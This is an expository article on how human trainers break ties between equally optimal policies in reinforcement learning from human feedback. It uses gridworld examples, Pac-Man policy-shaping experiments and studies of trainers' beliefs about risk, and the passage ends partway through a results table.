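# Which of Several Equally Good Behaviours Human Trainers Reward, and What This Does to Learning from Human Feedback

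## How an agent can have several equally good behaviours

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number after each action and gradually shifts towards actions that lead to higher numbers. Someone has to write the rule that produces these numbers, which is hard for many jobs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that helps around the house and a car in busy city traffic. In a large branch of the field, people therefore judge the agent's behaviour, either alongside the written rule or in place of it. When the rule gives two behaviours the same score, these people may still prefer one, and the agent learns from their judgements.

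Sahni, Harrison and colleagues built a very small example of this in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*. Their agent moves one square at a time on a board called a gridworld. Two equally long routes lead from its starting corner to a goal. One route is lined with pits, and the other has none beside it. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +10, and stepping into a pit gives −10. Both end the episode, which is one attempt at the task. If every move succeeds, the agent earns the same +10 on either route.

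The +10 and −10 make up the *reward function*, the rule that gives the agent a number for each step. Designers can write down a rule that misses part of what they want, so it helps to have a separate name, the *stated reward*, for the rule as written. The *dynamics* are how the world responds to actions: here a move takes the agent to the next square, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and on this board a situation is just a square. The *return* is the total reward over a stretch of behaviour. For a stretch $\tau$ of $H$ steps, Kaufmann and colleagues write it as

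$$R(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{h}R(s_h,a_h),$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the situation and the action at step $h$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

A route of $n$ moves that ends at the goal therefore returns $10\gamma^{n-1}$. Two routes with the same $n$ tie, whatever $\gamma$ is. Routes of different lengths also tie unless delay reduces the return. With $\gamma=0.9$, an eight-move route returns about 4.78 and a ten-move route about 3.87. With $\gamma=1$ and no penalty per move, an agent that wanders for a long time before reaching the goal does as well as one that walks straight there.

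An *optimal policy* is a policy whose expected return is at least as high as that of any other policy. The return is an expectation because the dynamics or the policy itself can be random. More than one policy can be optimal. Researchers write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return from taking action $a$ in square $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Two actions tie at a square when both have the highest $Q^*$ available there. Any policy that chooses only actions with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal, including one that chooses randomly between tied actions.

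In the two-route world the agent has such a choice only in the starting corner. Everywhere else a single move is best, so there are two optimal policies, not counting those that choose at random. Sahni and colleagues also built a ten-by-ten version in which 57 squares have two equally good moves. The agent's choice on one of these squares does not restrict its choice on another, so $k$ such squares give $2^k$ optimal policies. For 57 squares that is $2^{57}$, or about 144 quadrillion.

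That figure counts policies, and there are far fewer routes. Take an open board of three squares by three, with the start in one corner and the goal in the opposite one. Four squares offer two equally good moves, so there are $2^4=16$ optimal policies, but only six shortest routes. Many of the sixteen policies differ only on squares that the agent never visits. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the mathematics of such problems, distinguishes policies that are optimal from a given start from those that are "uniformly optimal", meaning optimal from every start. The $2^k$ formula counts only the uniformly optimal policies. A policy that is optimal from one start can be very poor from others. For example, an agent that has learned the pit-free route is still optimal from its usual corner, even if it would move badly when started among the pits.

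When several policies maximise an agent's reward equally well, theorists who want a definite choice have to add a rule for breaking the tie. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) puts all the possible distributions over outcomes in an arbitrary fixed order and picks the earliest of the best ones. A program learning to navigate a maze has no such list, and the route it settles on can depend on which one it happened to take first, or on slight encouragement from whoever is watching.

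### What a tie depends on

The two routes are equal only relative to the stated reward, the assumed dynamics, and an agent that carries out its policy without error. Changing any one of these can make one route better than the other.

The reward is the easiest to change. If the designers add a hundredth of a point for reaching the goal without ever having stood next to a pit, then with no discounting the safer route returns 10.01 and the other returns 10, so only the safer route is optimal. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes the same effect in language models. If the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, a long chain of reasoning and a short one tie when both reach the correct answer. With a small penalty for length, only the most concise of the correct answers remain optimal. But raising the penalty for entering a pit from 10 to 1,000 would not break the tie between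 the two routes, because an agent that makes no mistakes never enters a pit on either one.

That stops being true once moves can fail. One example is *Cliff Walking*, a standard test world in Gymnasium, which is a software library of practice problems for learning agents. The board has four rows of twelve squares, with the start and the goal at the two ends of the bottom row and a cliff filling the ten squares between them. Each move gives a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Walking along the edge takes 13 moves and keeping one row back takes 15, so the reward favours the edge by two points. But the world has an optional slippery setting, off by default. EnvPool's *Toy Text*, the documentation of another library with the same problem in it, gives the rule: the agent moves in the intended direction or in one of the two perpendicular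 ones, all three equally likely. The agent then has a one in three chance of going over on every step along the edge, which makes the edge a very bad choice even though the reward is unchanged.

Slippery ground in the two-route world would likewise make the pit-free route better. Sahni and colleagues call both routes optimal only "in a deterministic setting", where the same move always has the same result. Slipping breaks a tie only if it does more harm on one route than on the other. Another of their boards has two identical corridors and no pits, so a slip in one corridor sets the agent back exactly as much as a slip in the other.

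An agent can also make missteps on a floor that isn't slippery, because while it is learning it has to *explore*, which means trying actions, partly at random, to find out what they do. A random sideways step beside a pit ends the episode at −10, while on the other route it wastes a move at worst. The two routes therefore earn different amounts during training, even though a finished agent would earn the same on both. Unlike the effect of a slippery floor, this difference is usually temporary, because designers usually reduce exploration as learning goes on, and the routes become equal again as the random moves die out. Whether the routes are equally good therefore depends partly on whether the training period counts. Someone who watches a half-trained agent move erratically beside a row of pits could reasonably say that it does, and might deny that the routes were ever equally good.

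### How people tell an agent what they think

The *trainer* is the person who judges the agent's behaviour, called a teacher, labeller or annotator in some papers. In principle, a trainer could replace the reward function by giving a numerical reward at every step. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that this rarely works because it takes a lot of effort, the agent has to wait for each number, and people find it hard to keep their numbers consistent. Most methods therefore use feedback that is easier to give.

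One option is *evaluative feedback*, a "good" or "bad" on a single action. In the experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), participants watched a virtual dog step from tile to tile and rated every step with a slider, whose labels ran from scolding and a mild electric shock to praise and treats. If the agent's first move in the two-route world is towards the pits, a trainer can say "good", since the move is optimal under the stated reward, but can also say "bad" or nothing. If the trainer says "bad", the agent receives the same signal that it would get for walking into a wall, even though it made no mistake by the designers' rule. Kaufmann and colleagues point out another weakness of such ratings, which is that people tend to judge an action against the agent's behaviour so far, so the standard shifts as the agent improves.

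In a *pairwise comparison*, the trainer judges two stretches of behaviour against each other, say one walk along each route, and picks the better one. People find this easier than rating, and their answers tend to be less biased and more consistent, although each answer carries little information. Some researchers also let the trainer call the two equal, which they usually treat as an even chance of preferring either. Some also offer "cannot compare" and drop those pairs from the data. Kaufmann and colleagues mention one group that leaves out the "equal" option because it considers such cases too rare to matter much. That may be true across a whole task, but for a trainer comparing the two routes, "equal" is the answer that matches the stated reward. Without that option, the trainer has to express a preference that the reward does not support.

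A trainer can also give a *correction* by reviewing what the agent did and supplying a better version. (Kaufmann and colleagues call it an intervention if the trainer steps in while the agent is still moving, in which case it is uncertain what the agent would have done.) Some researchers treat the new version as a demonstration to copy. Others propose treating it as one half of a comparison, with the corrected behaviour preferred to the original. Under the second interpretation, a trainer who redraws the agent's path to avoid the pits is saying that the new route is better, and cannot indicate that the choice was only a matter of taste.

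What happens to these judgements next varies from method to method. Sahni and colleagues used policy shaping, which treats feedback as evidence about which action is right and does not add it up as reward. Their agent kept the +10 and the −10 throughout and took the feedback as extra guidance. (The feedback in these experiments came from simulated trainers, programs that follow a fixed rule in place of a person.)

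*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, usually does without a stated reward. In its most common form it runs in a loop. The system picks out stretches of the agent's behaviour, often in pairs, and people say which they prefer. A program then uses their answers to fit a *reward model*, a function that assigns numbers to behaviour so that the preferred stretches tend to have the higher return. The agent trains on those numbers with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, as if a designer had written them. Its new behaviour then supplies new stretches for people to judge. Developers of language models use the same approach, with written answers in place of walks across a board. Because the human judgements are the only source of information about the goal, a leaning that trainers share can become part of the reward.

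The rewards of +10 and −10 don't determine which way the agent should turn in the starting corner, so even a slight preference on the trainer's part may decide it. These preferences don't necessarily cancel out across trainers. In a companion study with human participants, Sahni, Harrison and colleagues (2016) found in *Policy shaping in domains with multiple optimal policies* that many wanted to steer the agent away from the pits. The agent has no obvious way to distinguish a trainer's preference from a fact about the task.

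## What trainers chose in experiments

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), Cederborg, Grover and colleagues found that human trainers were better than a simulated one. They had expected the opposite, and suspected that the people did better because an agent could win the game in more than one way.

### People and a program judge the same games

The game was Pac-Man, in which the agent has to eat all the food pellets in a maze without running into a ghost. The agent gains 10 points for each pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and loses 1 point for each time step and 500 for getting caught. The ghost moves straight ahead in corridors and turns at random at junctions. An agent can win by eating the pellets in various orders, but because of the time penalty, two winning strategies tie exactly only if they take equally long on average. Most of the good alternatives in the experiment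 were therefore probably near-ties.

The trainers were 26 volunteers from the university. They judged five-minute recordings of games the experimenters had played, some ending in a win and some in a death. After each move Pac-Man stood still for a moment, and the trainer could press one key for "correct action", another for "bad action", or neither. Each trainer had first played the game for five minutes and practised on a separate recording. They all judged the same moves, so no trainer's feedback could be better just because that trainer had seen more useful situations.

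To build the simulated trainer, the researchers had a program learn one policy that always won. The simulated trainer then compared every recorded move with the move this policy would have made. It gave the feedback "good" if they matched, "bad" if they differed, and none for moves that had never come up while the program was learning.

Each set of judgements then went to a new agent, which learned from the game's own score and, through policy shaping, from the judgements. For a given action in a given situation, let $\Delta$ be the number of "good" judgements minus the number of "bad" ones. The agent puts the probability that the action is right at

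$$P_c=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}},$$

where $C$ is the assumed chance that any one judgement is correct. Cederborg and colleagues set $C$ to 0.7. A single "good" therefore gives 0.7, a single "bad" gives 0.3, and no judgement at all gives 0.5. The agent multiplies this number by the probability that its own experience assigns to the action, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that its experience favours two moves equally and rules out the rest. If the trainer has approved both, the agent picks each of them half the time. If the trainer has called one good and the other bad, the split is 70 to 30.

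Agents eventually mastered both boards whatever feedback they received, so the researchers compared the average score over the first 1,000 games, which is higher when an agent learns faster.

| Feedback | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No trainer | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated trainer | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

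The simulated trainer added 18 points on each board. People with open instructions added 36 on one board and 59 on the other. The 95% margins of error for the people's scores, about 1 point on board 2 and 4 on board 3, are too narrow for a claim about human trainers in general. The researchers calculated them as if all 780 learning runs were independent, although each of the 26 people accounted for thirty runs.

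The researchers found that the simulated trainer had labelled a number of moves bad even though they led to a win, because its own policy would have won in another way. Its feedback was still better than none, since it was right in the most dangerous situations, where only one move escapes the ghost, and it never recommended walking into the ghost. In the two-route world from the previous section, a simulated trainer whose policy took one route would label the first step along the other a mistake.

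The researchers suggested that people may approve of several good strategies. They wrote in their abstract that this "might be" the reason for the better scores, but stated it as a fact in their conclusions. A year later, Sahni and colleagues, including Cederborg, pointed out that the experiment was not designed to test this. They added that the human trainers might instead have favoured some good moves over others, guiding the agent towards winning strategies it could learn faster. The scores are compatible with both explanations. They could also be better because people could judge any move they saw, while the simulated trainer could not judge moves outside its own experience. Deciding between these explanations would require a count of how people judged different good moves in the same situation, which the paper does not include.

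### What silence means

The human trainers pressed neither key for about 30% of the moves. When two moves are equally good, the agent's choice between them depends a lot on how it treats this silence. Suppose a trainer approves the first step along one route and stays silent about the first step along the other. By the formula above, the two steps get 0.7 and 0.5, so the agent takes the approved route about 58% of the time. With the same feedback, it would take that route 50% of the time if its designers had programmed it to count silence as "good", and 70% of the time if they had programmed it to count silence as "bad".

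Cederborg and colleagues tried to control what silence meant by changing the instructions. They showed the trainers the same recordings again, mirrored so that they would not look familiar. They told thirteen trainers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and asked them to press "bad" whenever it could have done better and "good" only if they were sure it had taken the best action. They told the other thirteen that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better, and asked them to press "good" for reasonable moves and "bad" only for serious mistakes.

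The scores fell to 447 and 371, roughly the level of the simulated trainer, under the instruction that silence meant "good". They were 459 and 410 under the opposite instruction, nearly as high as with open instructions. Tiredness might explain a small drop, since everyone received these instructions after the open ones, but it can't easily explain the gap between the two groups.

The wording of the instructions may explain part of the gap, although the researchers did not test this. A trainer who reserves "good" for the best action might approve neither of two equally good actions. Even a slight preference could lead the same trainer to press "bad" for the less favoured one, because Pac-Man could have done better. A trainer who presses "good" for every reasonable action will approve both. So the instructions can change the feedback trainers give on a tie without changing their opinion of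 the two actions.

The researchers also went back to the judgements made under open instructions and varied how the agent interpreted silence. Counting it as "good" improved learning on both boards, and was the better choice even for trainers who had heard that silence would mean "bad". One explanation is that most of the recorded moves were better than random ones, since random play nearly always ends in death and the experimenters won some of their games. An artificial set of judgements that called every recorded move good worked significantly better than one that called every move bad. An agent that counts silence as approval is therefore partly imitating a fairly good player, so the improvement alone does not show that people stay silent when they are satisfied.

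Trainers also differ in how they use silence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* describes some who give no feedback when an action is correct and others who give none when it is wrong, and its user studies found a variety of such strategies. If the agent heads towards the pits and the trainer says nothing, the silence may mean "fine" from one trainer and "not that way" from another. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, criticise algorithms that assume everyone gives feedback in the same way. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes trainers who mainly reward, mainly punish or hardly respond, and mentions that experience of training pets can influence which of these a person becomes.

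### Asking trainers which route they preferred

The Pac-Man result led Sahni and colleagues to recruit ten graduate students who were not familiar with the project. The students watched an agent follow fixed policies on two small boards, the one with pits along one of its two routes and the one with two identical corridors. An arrow marked the agent's latest move, and the students gave positive or negative feedback. Afterwards the researchers asked each student which optimal policy, if any, they had favoured while teaching.

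On the board with pits, six of the ten trainers said they preferred the safer path to the one beside the pits, usually because it was "less dangerous" or the agent was less likely to fall into a pit. The other four stated no preference. On the board with two corridors, none of the ten had a preference, because the corridors "looked identical".

If the students had simply tended to favour one side of the screen, some of them should also have favoured one of the corridors. None did, which suggests that the pits made the difference.

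The figure of 60% is much less certain because it comes from six people out of ten. The 95% confidence interval for the share among similar students runs from about 26% to 88%. The direction of the preference is better supported. If people with a preference were equally likely to favour either route, there would be only a 1 in 64 chance that all six would choose the safe one.

The four students without a preference thought about the task differently. One wanted the agent to reach the goal as fast as possible, which is a reason to be indifferent because the routes are equally long. Another based the feedback on the agent's first action. A trainer who does this might encourage whichever route the agent starts on, and so teach only that route despite having no favourite. Participant 6 explained, "I wanted the agent to know more than one path", which is a preference for teaching both routes rather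 than indifference between them.

### Preferences people state and feedback they give

All of these answers come from interviews. In the abstract, Sahni and colleagues write that 60% "prefer to discourage" exploration in the risky part of the board, whereas the body of the paper reports that the six students "preferred the safer path". Someone who prefers the safer path can still press "good" when the agent turns towards the pits, because the move is correct. Discouraging the agent would mean pressing "bad", or at least withholding approval. The students did give feedback during the study, but the paper does not report it, so it is unknown how many of the six marked down the risky route. The paper also does not state whether the students knew that the agent's moves never fail. A student who thought the agent might slip would not have regarded the routes as equal.

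The feedback trainers give probably differs from the preferences they state in interviews. In the virtual dog experiment in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, the dog behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts, depending on which of three groups the participant was in. Participants who had seen bad behaviour tended to rate the first step of the final attempt positively, with a median of 24, while the others tended to rate it negatively. A trainer who prefers the safe route might therefore praise a step towards the pits if the agent had previously kept walking into walls.

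People may also give stronger feedback than their own opinions would suggest. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite evidence that people often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system, and sometimes override their own judgement to teach it a norm they consider desirable. A trainer who sees little difference between the routes could still press "bad" near the pits because they think a machine should learn caution. In their own experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that changing only the wording of the question could alter which stretch of behaviour people chose, though not in every setting they tried. Asking trainers which path they preferred is different from asking whether the last move was good, and their answers may not agree.

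### Ties in later studies

The same group's next paper used simulated trainers, so it provides no evidence about what people choose. There appears to be no later study in which people train an agent on an exact tie between a safe route and a risky one, though a few later experiments include parts of this design.

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which people chose between two routes around an obstacle, without training an agent. The routes were equally long and mirror images of each other, and 19 of 40 people (47.5%) went left, about what one would expect from tossing a coin. The researchers had made the routes symmetrical because they thought that people might otherwise care about things outside the instructions, such as how close a route came to the obstacle. Neither route was riskier than the other, so the result resembles the one from the two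 corridors. A second group, of 37 people, saw the same left-hand route and three equally long routes on the right. In this group 41% went left, and among the rest slightly more chose the route that stayed longest in the rightmost column than chose either of the others. People may therefore lean a little towards one of several equally good routes even without any danger, although in so small a group the lean could be chance.

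In the experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), trainers compared pairs of short drives by a delivery van on a ten-by-ten board, where reaching the destination earned 50 points and hitting a sheep lost 50. The researchers first taught them the rewards as sums of money, so that they knew what counted as a good result. Trainers could choose the left drive, the right drive, "same" or "can't tell", which would suit a study of ties. After excluding people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. However, they selected the pairs to test whether people judge a drive only by the points collected along the way or also by how promising its start and end positions are. They did not separately analyse pairs in which two equally good drives differed only in how close they came to a sheep. They also removed the 35 people who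 had ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. They took this preference as a sign of misunderstanding or inattention, which it probably was, but the filter would also remove anyone who was unusually relaxed about danger.

In the largest recent experiment, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026, *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*) recorded the feedback that 211 people gave while helping an elf plan a walk to a cookie across ground full of holes. Participants picked the better of two plans, dragged a plan into a new shape, or placed obstacles to make the elf plan again. They never saw the elf walk. The researchers told some participants that the ground was stable and others that it was slippery. People who thought a slip was more likely gave feedback that fitted the safer plans better, and this held for all three kinds of feedback.

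The researchers' reward function favoured the routes close to the holes, because they were shorter and it deducted a point for each step. The participants had simpler instructions, to get to the cookie and not fall in. If they believed that the ground was stable, a short walk along the edge and a long walk around it would both achieve that. This is close to the choice that Sahni's students faced, but with twenty times as many people and a record of what they did. However, Shaheen and colleagues combined the feedback into standardised scores and did not report how many people on stable ground still sent Elfie the long way round. They have published the anonymised data, so another researcher could count them.

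## Why trainers favour the safer route

The six students who preferred the route away from the pits mostly gave the danger as their reason. This is a good reason only if the agent can fall in, and a short calculation gives the cost of even a small chance. Suppose that the risky route has $n$ steps beside the pits and that the agent has a chance $e$ of falling in at each one. It gets past them all with probability $(1-e)^n$ and earns 10. Otherwise it earns −10. Ignoring discounting, the expected return of the route is

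$$10(1-e)^n-10\left[1-(1-e)^n\right]=20(1-e)^n-10.$$

The safe route still returns 10, because a misstep there only wastes a move. With $n=5$, the risky route is worth the same as the safe one when $e=0$, about 9 when $e=0.01$, and about 5.5 when $e=0.05$. When $e=0.13$, the agent falls in about half the time, so the expected return is about zero.

Trainers don't have to know $e$ to prefer the safe route. If a trainer is 90% sure that moves never fail but thinks there is a 10% chance that $e$ is 0.05, the risky route is worth about 9.5 to them, which is less than the safe route's 10. No value of $e$ makes the risky route better, so any doubt about whether moves can fail favours the safe one. The routes are equally long, so the agent loses no reward by avoiding the pits.

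The penalty for falling in also matters once $e$ is above zero. If the penalty were 1,000 points and $e$ were 0.05, the risky route would be worth about −218. A trainer who imagines a real robot falling into a real pit may have a penalty of that size in mind, regardless of the one the designers specified.

An agent may fall because it moves randomly during training, because the ground is slippery, or because it still makes mistakes after training. A trainer can be right to favour the safe route in all of these cases, but the preference should last longer in some than in others.

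### Random moves while the agent learns

Suppose that an agent explores by picking a random direction 20% of the time. On a square with a pit on one side, it then has a 5% chance of stepping into the pit, which is the $e$ of 0.05 used above. (Its chance of falling in somewhere along the route is slightly higher than the formula gives, since a random step backwards means passing the same pit twice.)

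John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, considered what an agent that keeps exploring should learn. Q-learning, the most popular method at the time, estimates $Q^*$, the value of each action if the agent makes only the best moves afterwards. An exploring agent sometimes moves at random, so the action with the highest $Q^*$ can be the wrong one for it. John changed the learning rule so that the estimates account for these random moves.

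In one of John's examples, which Littman and Szepesvári (1996) describe in *A Generalized Reinforcement-Learning Model*, the agent has to act at random 5% of the time. An optimal policy is then the best of the policies that obey this restriction. If the random move is equally likely to be any of those available, the value of a square $s$ is

$$V(s)=0.95\,\max_a Q(s,a)+0.05\,\overline{Q}(s),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and continuing under the same restriction, and $\overline{Q}(s)$ is the average of $Q(s,a)$ over all the moves. Beside a pit, one of the moves in that average is worth −10. This lowers the value of the square, and then the value of the squares that lead to it, all the way back to the starting corner. With five squares that each have a pit on one side, the risky route comes out at a little under 9. Littman and Szepesvári proved that an agent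 using John's rule does arrive at the best policy under the restriction.

Another learning rule, Sarsa, takes exploration into account more simply. After each move, Q-learning updates its estimate for that move using the best action available on the new square, whereas Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, even if it is random. Some of the actions taken beside the pits end badly, which lowers the estimates for that whole route. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, explain that a learner of this kind tends to avoid places where exploring is more dangerous. It does this without a trainer, so a trainer who steers an exploring agent away from the pits is encouraging a preference that the agent would eventually learn from its own experience.

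The larger a risky option's initial lead, the more exploration it takes to make a safer option the better choice. *13.7 On-Policy Learning*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives an example in which an agent can go up, towards a dangerous area, or right. Without random moves, going up is worth 23.28 and going right 19.48. Going up is still slightly better when 10% of the agent's moves are random (13.95 to 13.04), but going right is better when 20% are (9.27 to 7.90).

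On the *Cliff Walking* board described earlier, the route along the edge scores only two points more than the higher row, and a fall loses about a hundred. If the agent never fell from the higher row, a roughly one in 500 chance of falling at each step along the edge would cancel that advantage. In the two-route world, the routes score equally without exploration, and any exploration makes the safe route better.

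Even when no route is dangerous, one of several equally good routes can be easier to learn by exploring. Sahni and colleagues mention that John noticed an agent can learn a route along a wall faster than one across open floor. Suppose that the goal is in the corner opposite the start. On open floor, two of the four moves lead away from the goal, so a random move is a step backwards half the time. Along the top wall, only one move leads away from it, because another runs into the wall and leaves the agent where it was. A trainer who encourages the wall route would therefore save the agent time.

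A trainer has good reason to favour the safe route, at least if falls during training matter. They matter a great deal for a physical robot, but in a simulation they mainly slow the learning down.

The agent should keep favouring the safer route, away from the pits, after training only if it keeps exploring. Singh and colleagues proved that Sarsa ends up with an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action but makes random moves less and less often, so that in the limit it always takes the action it rates highest. In the two-route world, this makes the routes equally good again. *13.7 On-Policy Learning* similarly recommends Sarsa for an agent that will still be exploring when people use it, and suggests that Q-learning may suit one that learns first and then acts without exploring.

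A trainer's judgements don't change by themselves in this way. If a trainer pressed "bad" near the pits because the agent was moving erratically, that "bad" stays in the data after the erratic moves stop.

### Ground that slips

Slippery ground will still be a hazard after training ends. A trainer who favours the safe route there makes the same choice that follows from the designers' own rule, and the finished agent should keep to that route.

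However, the trainer has to be right about how slippery the ground is. Shaheen and colleagues, whose participants helped an elf plan a walk to a cookie, tested how much people's feedback depends on what they believe about the ground. They built 20 maps, each with six rows, twelve columns and 12 to 25 holes. For each map, they worked out the best policy for stable ground and the best policy for slippery ground, where an elf on any tile next to a hole had a one in three chance of sliding towards it. An elf that crosses five such tiles on slippery ground has only a 13% chance of getting through.

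The experiment changed people's beliefs in two stages. The researchers first randomly assigned each of the 211 participants to maps showing either dry grass or ice and snow. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely the elf was to slip on a plan that ran along the edge of the holes, and drew some plans of their own. The researchers then told them, again at random, either that the ground was stable and the edges completely safe, or that the tiles were extremely slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. The participants rated the danger again and gave three kinds of feedback (choosing between plans, reshaping them and placing obstacles), with five scored maps for each. The researchers scored how much closer the resulting plans were to the best plans for slippery ground than to the best plans for stable ground.

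Comparing the people who received different information would show whether the information changed their feedback, but not whether it did so by changing their minds about the danger. They might, for example, have drawn longer routes simply because they thought the researchers wanted them to. To separate these possibilities, Shaheen and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, here the danger rating, and the part that does not.

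Among people who saw grass, those who read that the ground was stable rated the danger 1.326 standard deviations lower than those who read that it was slippery. Among people in the grass group who read the same thing, a rating one standard deviation higher went with feedback 0.448 standard deviations closer to the cautious plans. Multiplying these two estimates gives the *indirect effect*, the change in feedback that passes through beliefs about the danger. It was −0.593, with a 95% interval from −0.920 to −0.292. The minus sign means that reading that the ground was stable moved the feedback towards the plans near the holes.

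Among people who saw ice, the indirect effect was −0.327, with an interval from −0.547 to −0.149. Both intervals exclude zero. The effect looks smaller with ice, perhaps because some people doubted that an icy surface was stable, but the interval for the difference between the two groups includes zero. The effect also showed no sign of depending on which of the three kinds of feedback people gave.

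Belief accounts for a little over half of the information's total effect in the grass group and about a third in the ice group. The rest is a direct effect that did not pass through the ratings, of −0.475 with grass and −0.662 with ice. A single question with five possible answers may have missed some of what people believed. Some participants may also have taken the information as a hint about which path to choose. The researchers tried to avoid this by only describing the ground, but the slippery version began "BE CAREFUL!" and the stable version began "Relax".

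The evidence for the indirect effect is also weaker than the evidence for the overall effect of the information, because the researchers randomised what people read but could not randomise what they then believed. A nervous person might both rate the danger higher and draw a wider route, without the rating causing the route. The researchers adjusted for the ratings and plans people gave before receiving the new information, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

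Nearly all the participants (97%) were affiliated with Arizona State University. About four in five were undergraduates, and the average age was 20. The two descriptions of the ground also differed about as much as they could, whereas a trainer's mistake about a real robot may be much subtler.

The researchers never showed the elf's walk, because seeing her slip or stay upright would have changed participants' beliefs during the experiment. Most trainers do watch the agent, and one who sees it pass the pits a hundred times without slipping might stop worrying. Shaheen and colleagues doubt that this would always happen, since a cautious trainer may never let the agent try the route past the pits. The problem could be worse when the two routes are equally long, because the agent loses no reward by avoiding the pits and no one would have reason, from its score, to question the trainer's belief.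 If the risky route were shorter, the designers might at least notice that the agent was taking longer than necessary.

If the belief is false, the preference is a mistake from the start. The agent still earns 10 on the safe route, so the mistake does no harm on this board. But a method that assumes trainers know the board may wrongly infer that they dislike the part they avoid.

### An agent that stays imperfect

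Some agents still make mistakes after training. They may have had too little data, the program may be too simple to represent the best policy, or a robot's motors may be unable to do exactly what the program commands. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate the problem with a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or by a longer one well away from it. A trainer compares a clip of each. If the car will drive perfectly, the trainer should prefer the cliff road because it takes less time. But a car that learns to prefer the cliff road and copies the clip imperfectly may go over the edge, either on the stretch shown in the clip or later, because the clip ends with the car still on the cliff road.

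The cliff road may not look like a gamble from the agent's side, since the agent chooses its own later moves. Dandekar and colleagues point out that the trainer can influence only the current choice and has to guess how the agent will behave after that. In their small example, a safe action returns 0, and a risky one leads to a situation in which the agent can either win or lose. The risky action is better if the agent will then usually make the winning move, and worse if it will usually lose. Two trainers who want the same thing can therefore disagree about the risky action because they expect different later moves from the agent.

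Dandekar and colleagues turn this into a model of how people compare two stretches of behaviour. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the trainer expects the agent to follow after training. The *advantage* $A^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how much better the agent would do by taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards than by following $\pi$ from the start. The model gives the probability that the trainer prefers stretch 1 to stretch 2 as

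$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{\alpha A_1}}{e^{\alpha A_1}+e^{\alpha A_2}},$$

where $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the discounted sums of the advantages along each stretch. In this formula $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718…, unrelated to the chance of falling. The number $\alpha$ describes how consistently the trainer picks the stretch with the higher sum.

Suppose a trainer compares the first step along each route in the two-route world. If the trainer expects the agent never to fall, the two advantages are equal and the model gives each step a probability of one half. If the trainer expects a 5% chance of falling at each of five steps, with the same stated reward, the safe step is better by about 4.5 points. With $\alpha=1$, the trainer chooses the safe step about 99% of the time.

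### What trainers ought to assume

According to Dandekar and colleagues, a trainer should compare behaviours as if the agent will become as good as training on the available pairs could make it. If the agent can learn and carry out any policy, and trainers provide unlimited comparisons without errors, it will become perfect, so trainers should assume perfection. If the agent has a lasting weakness, they should allow for it. The researchers present this as a theoretical ideal and do not suggest calculating it, since nobody knows before training how good the agent will become.

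This standard counts only the return after training. A trainer following it would ignore a half-trained agent's random steps if those steps would eventually stop. Whether that is right depends on whether the designers also care about falls during training, so the designers would have to tell the trainer if they do.

In the two-route world, a trainer does more harm by underestimating the agent's risk of falling than by overestimating it. Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a trainer misjudges the value of one action in one situation by $\delta$, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ in expected return. With $\gamma=0.9$ that is ten times $\delta$, but the agent can lose that much only if it keeps returning to the same situation. In the two-route world it chooses once per attempt, so it loses at most $\delta$. If the agent has a 5% chance of falling at each step and the trainer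 thinks it has none, the trainer overrates the risky route by about 4.5 points, and an agent that takes it loses that much on average. If the trainer instead expects the same risk from an agent that never falls, the error is just as large, but the agent takes the safe route, earns 10 and loses nothing.

Excessive caution does not lower the agent's return here, but only because the routes are equally good. Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the safer route was longer. On a seven-by-seven board, the agent lost a point for each move, gained 200 for reaching the goal, and lost 200 for entering either of two cliff squares between the start and the goal. The shortest route around the cliff takes eight moves and passes right beside it, while a route one square further away takes ten. A simulated trainer compared random walks, assuming that the agent would make a certain share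 of its moves at random. The researchers then trained agents that actually made 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of their moves at random, and measured their average returns.

| Random moves the trainer assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
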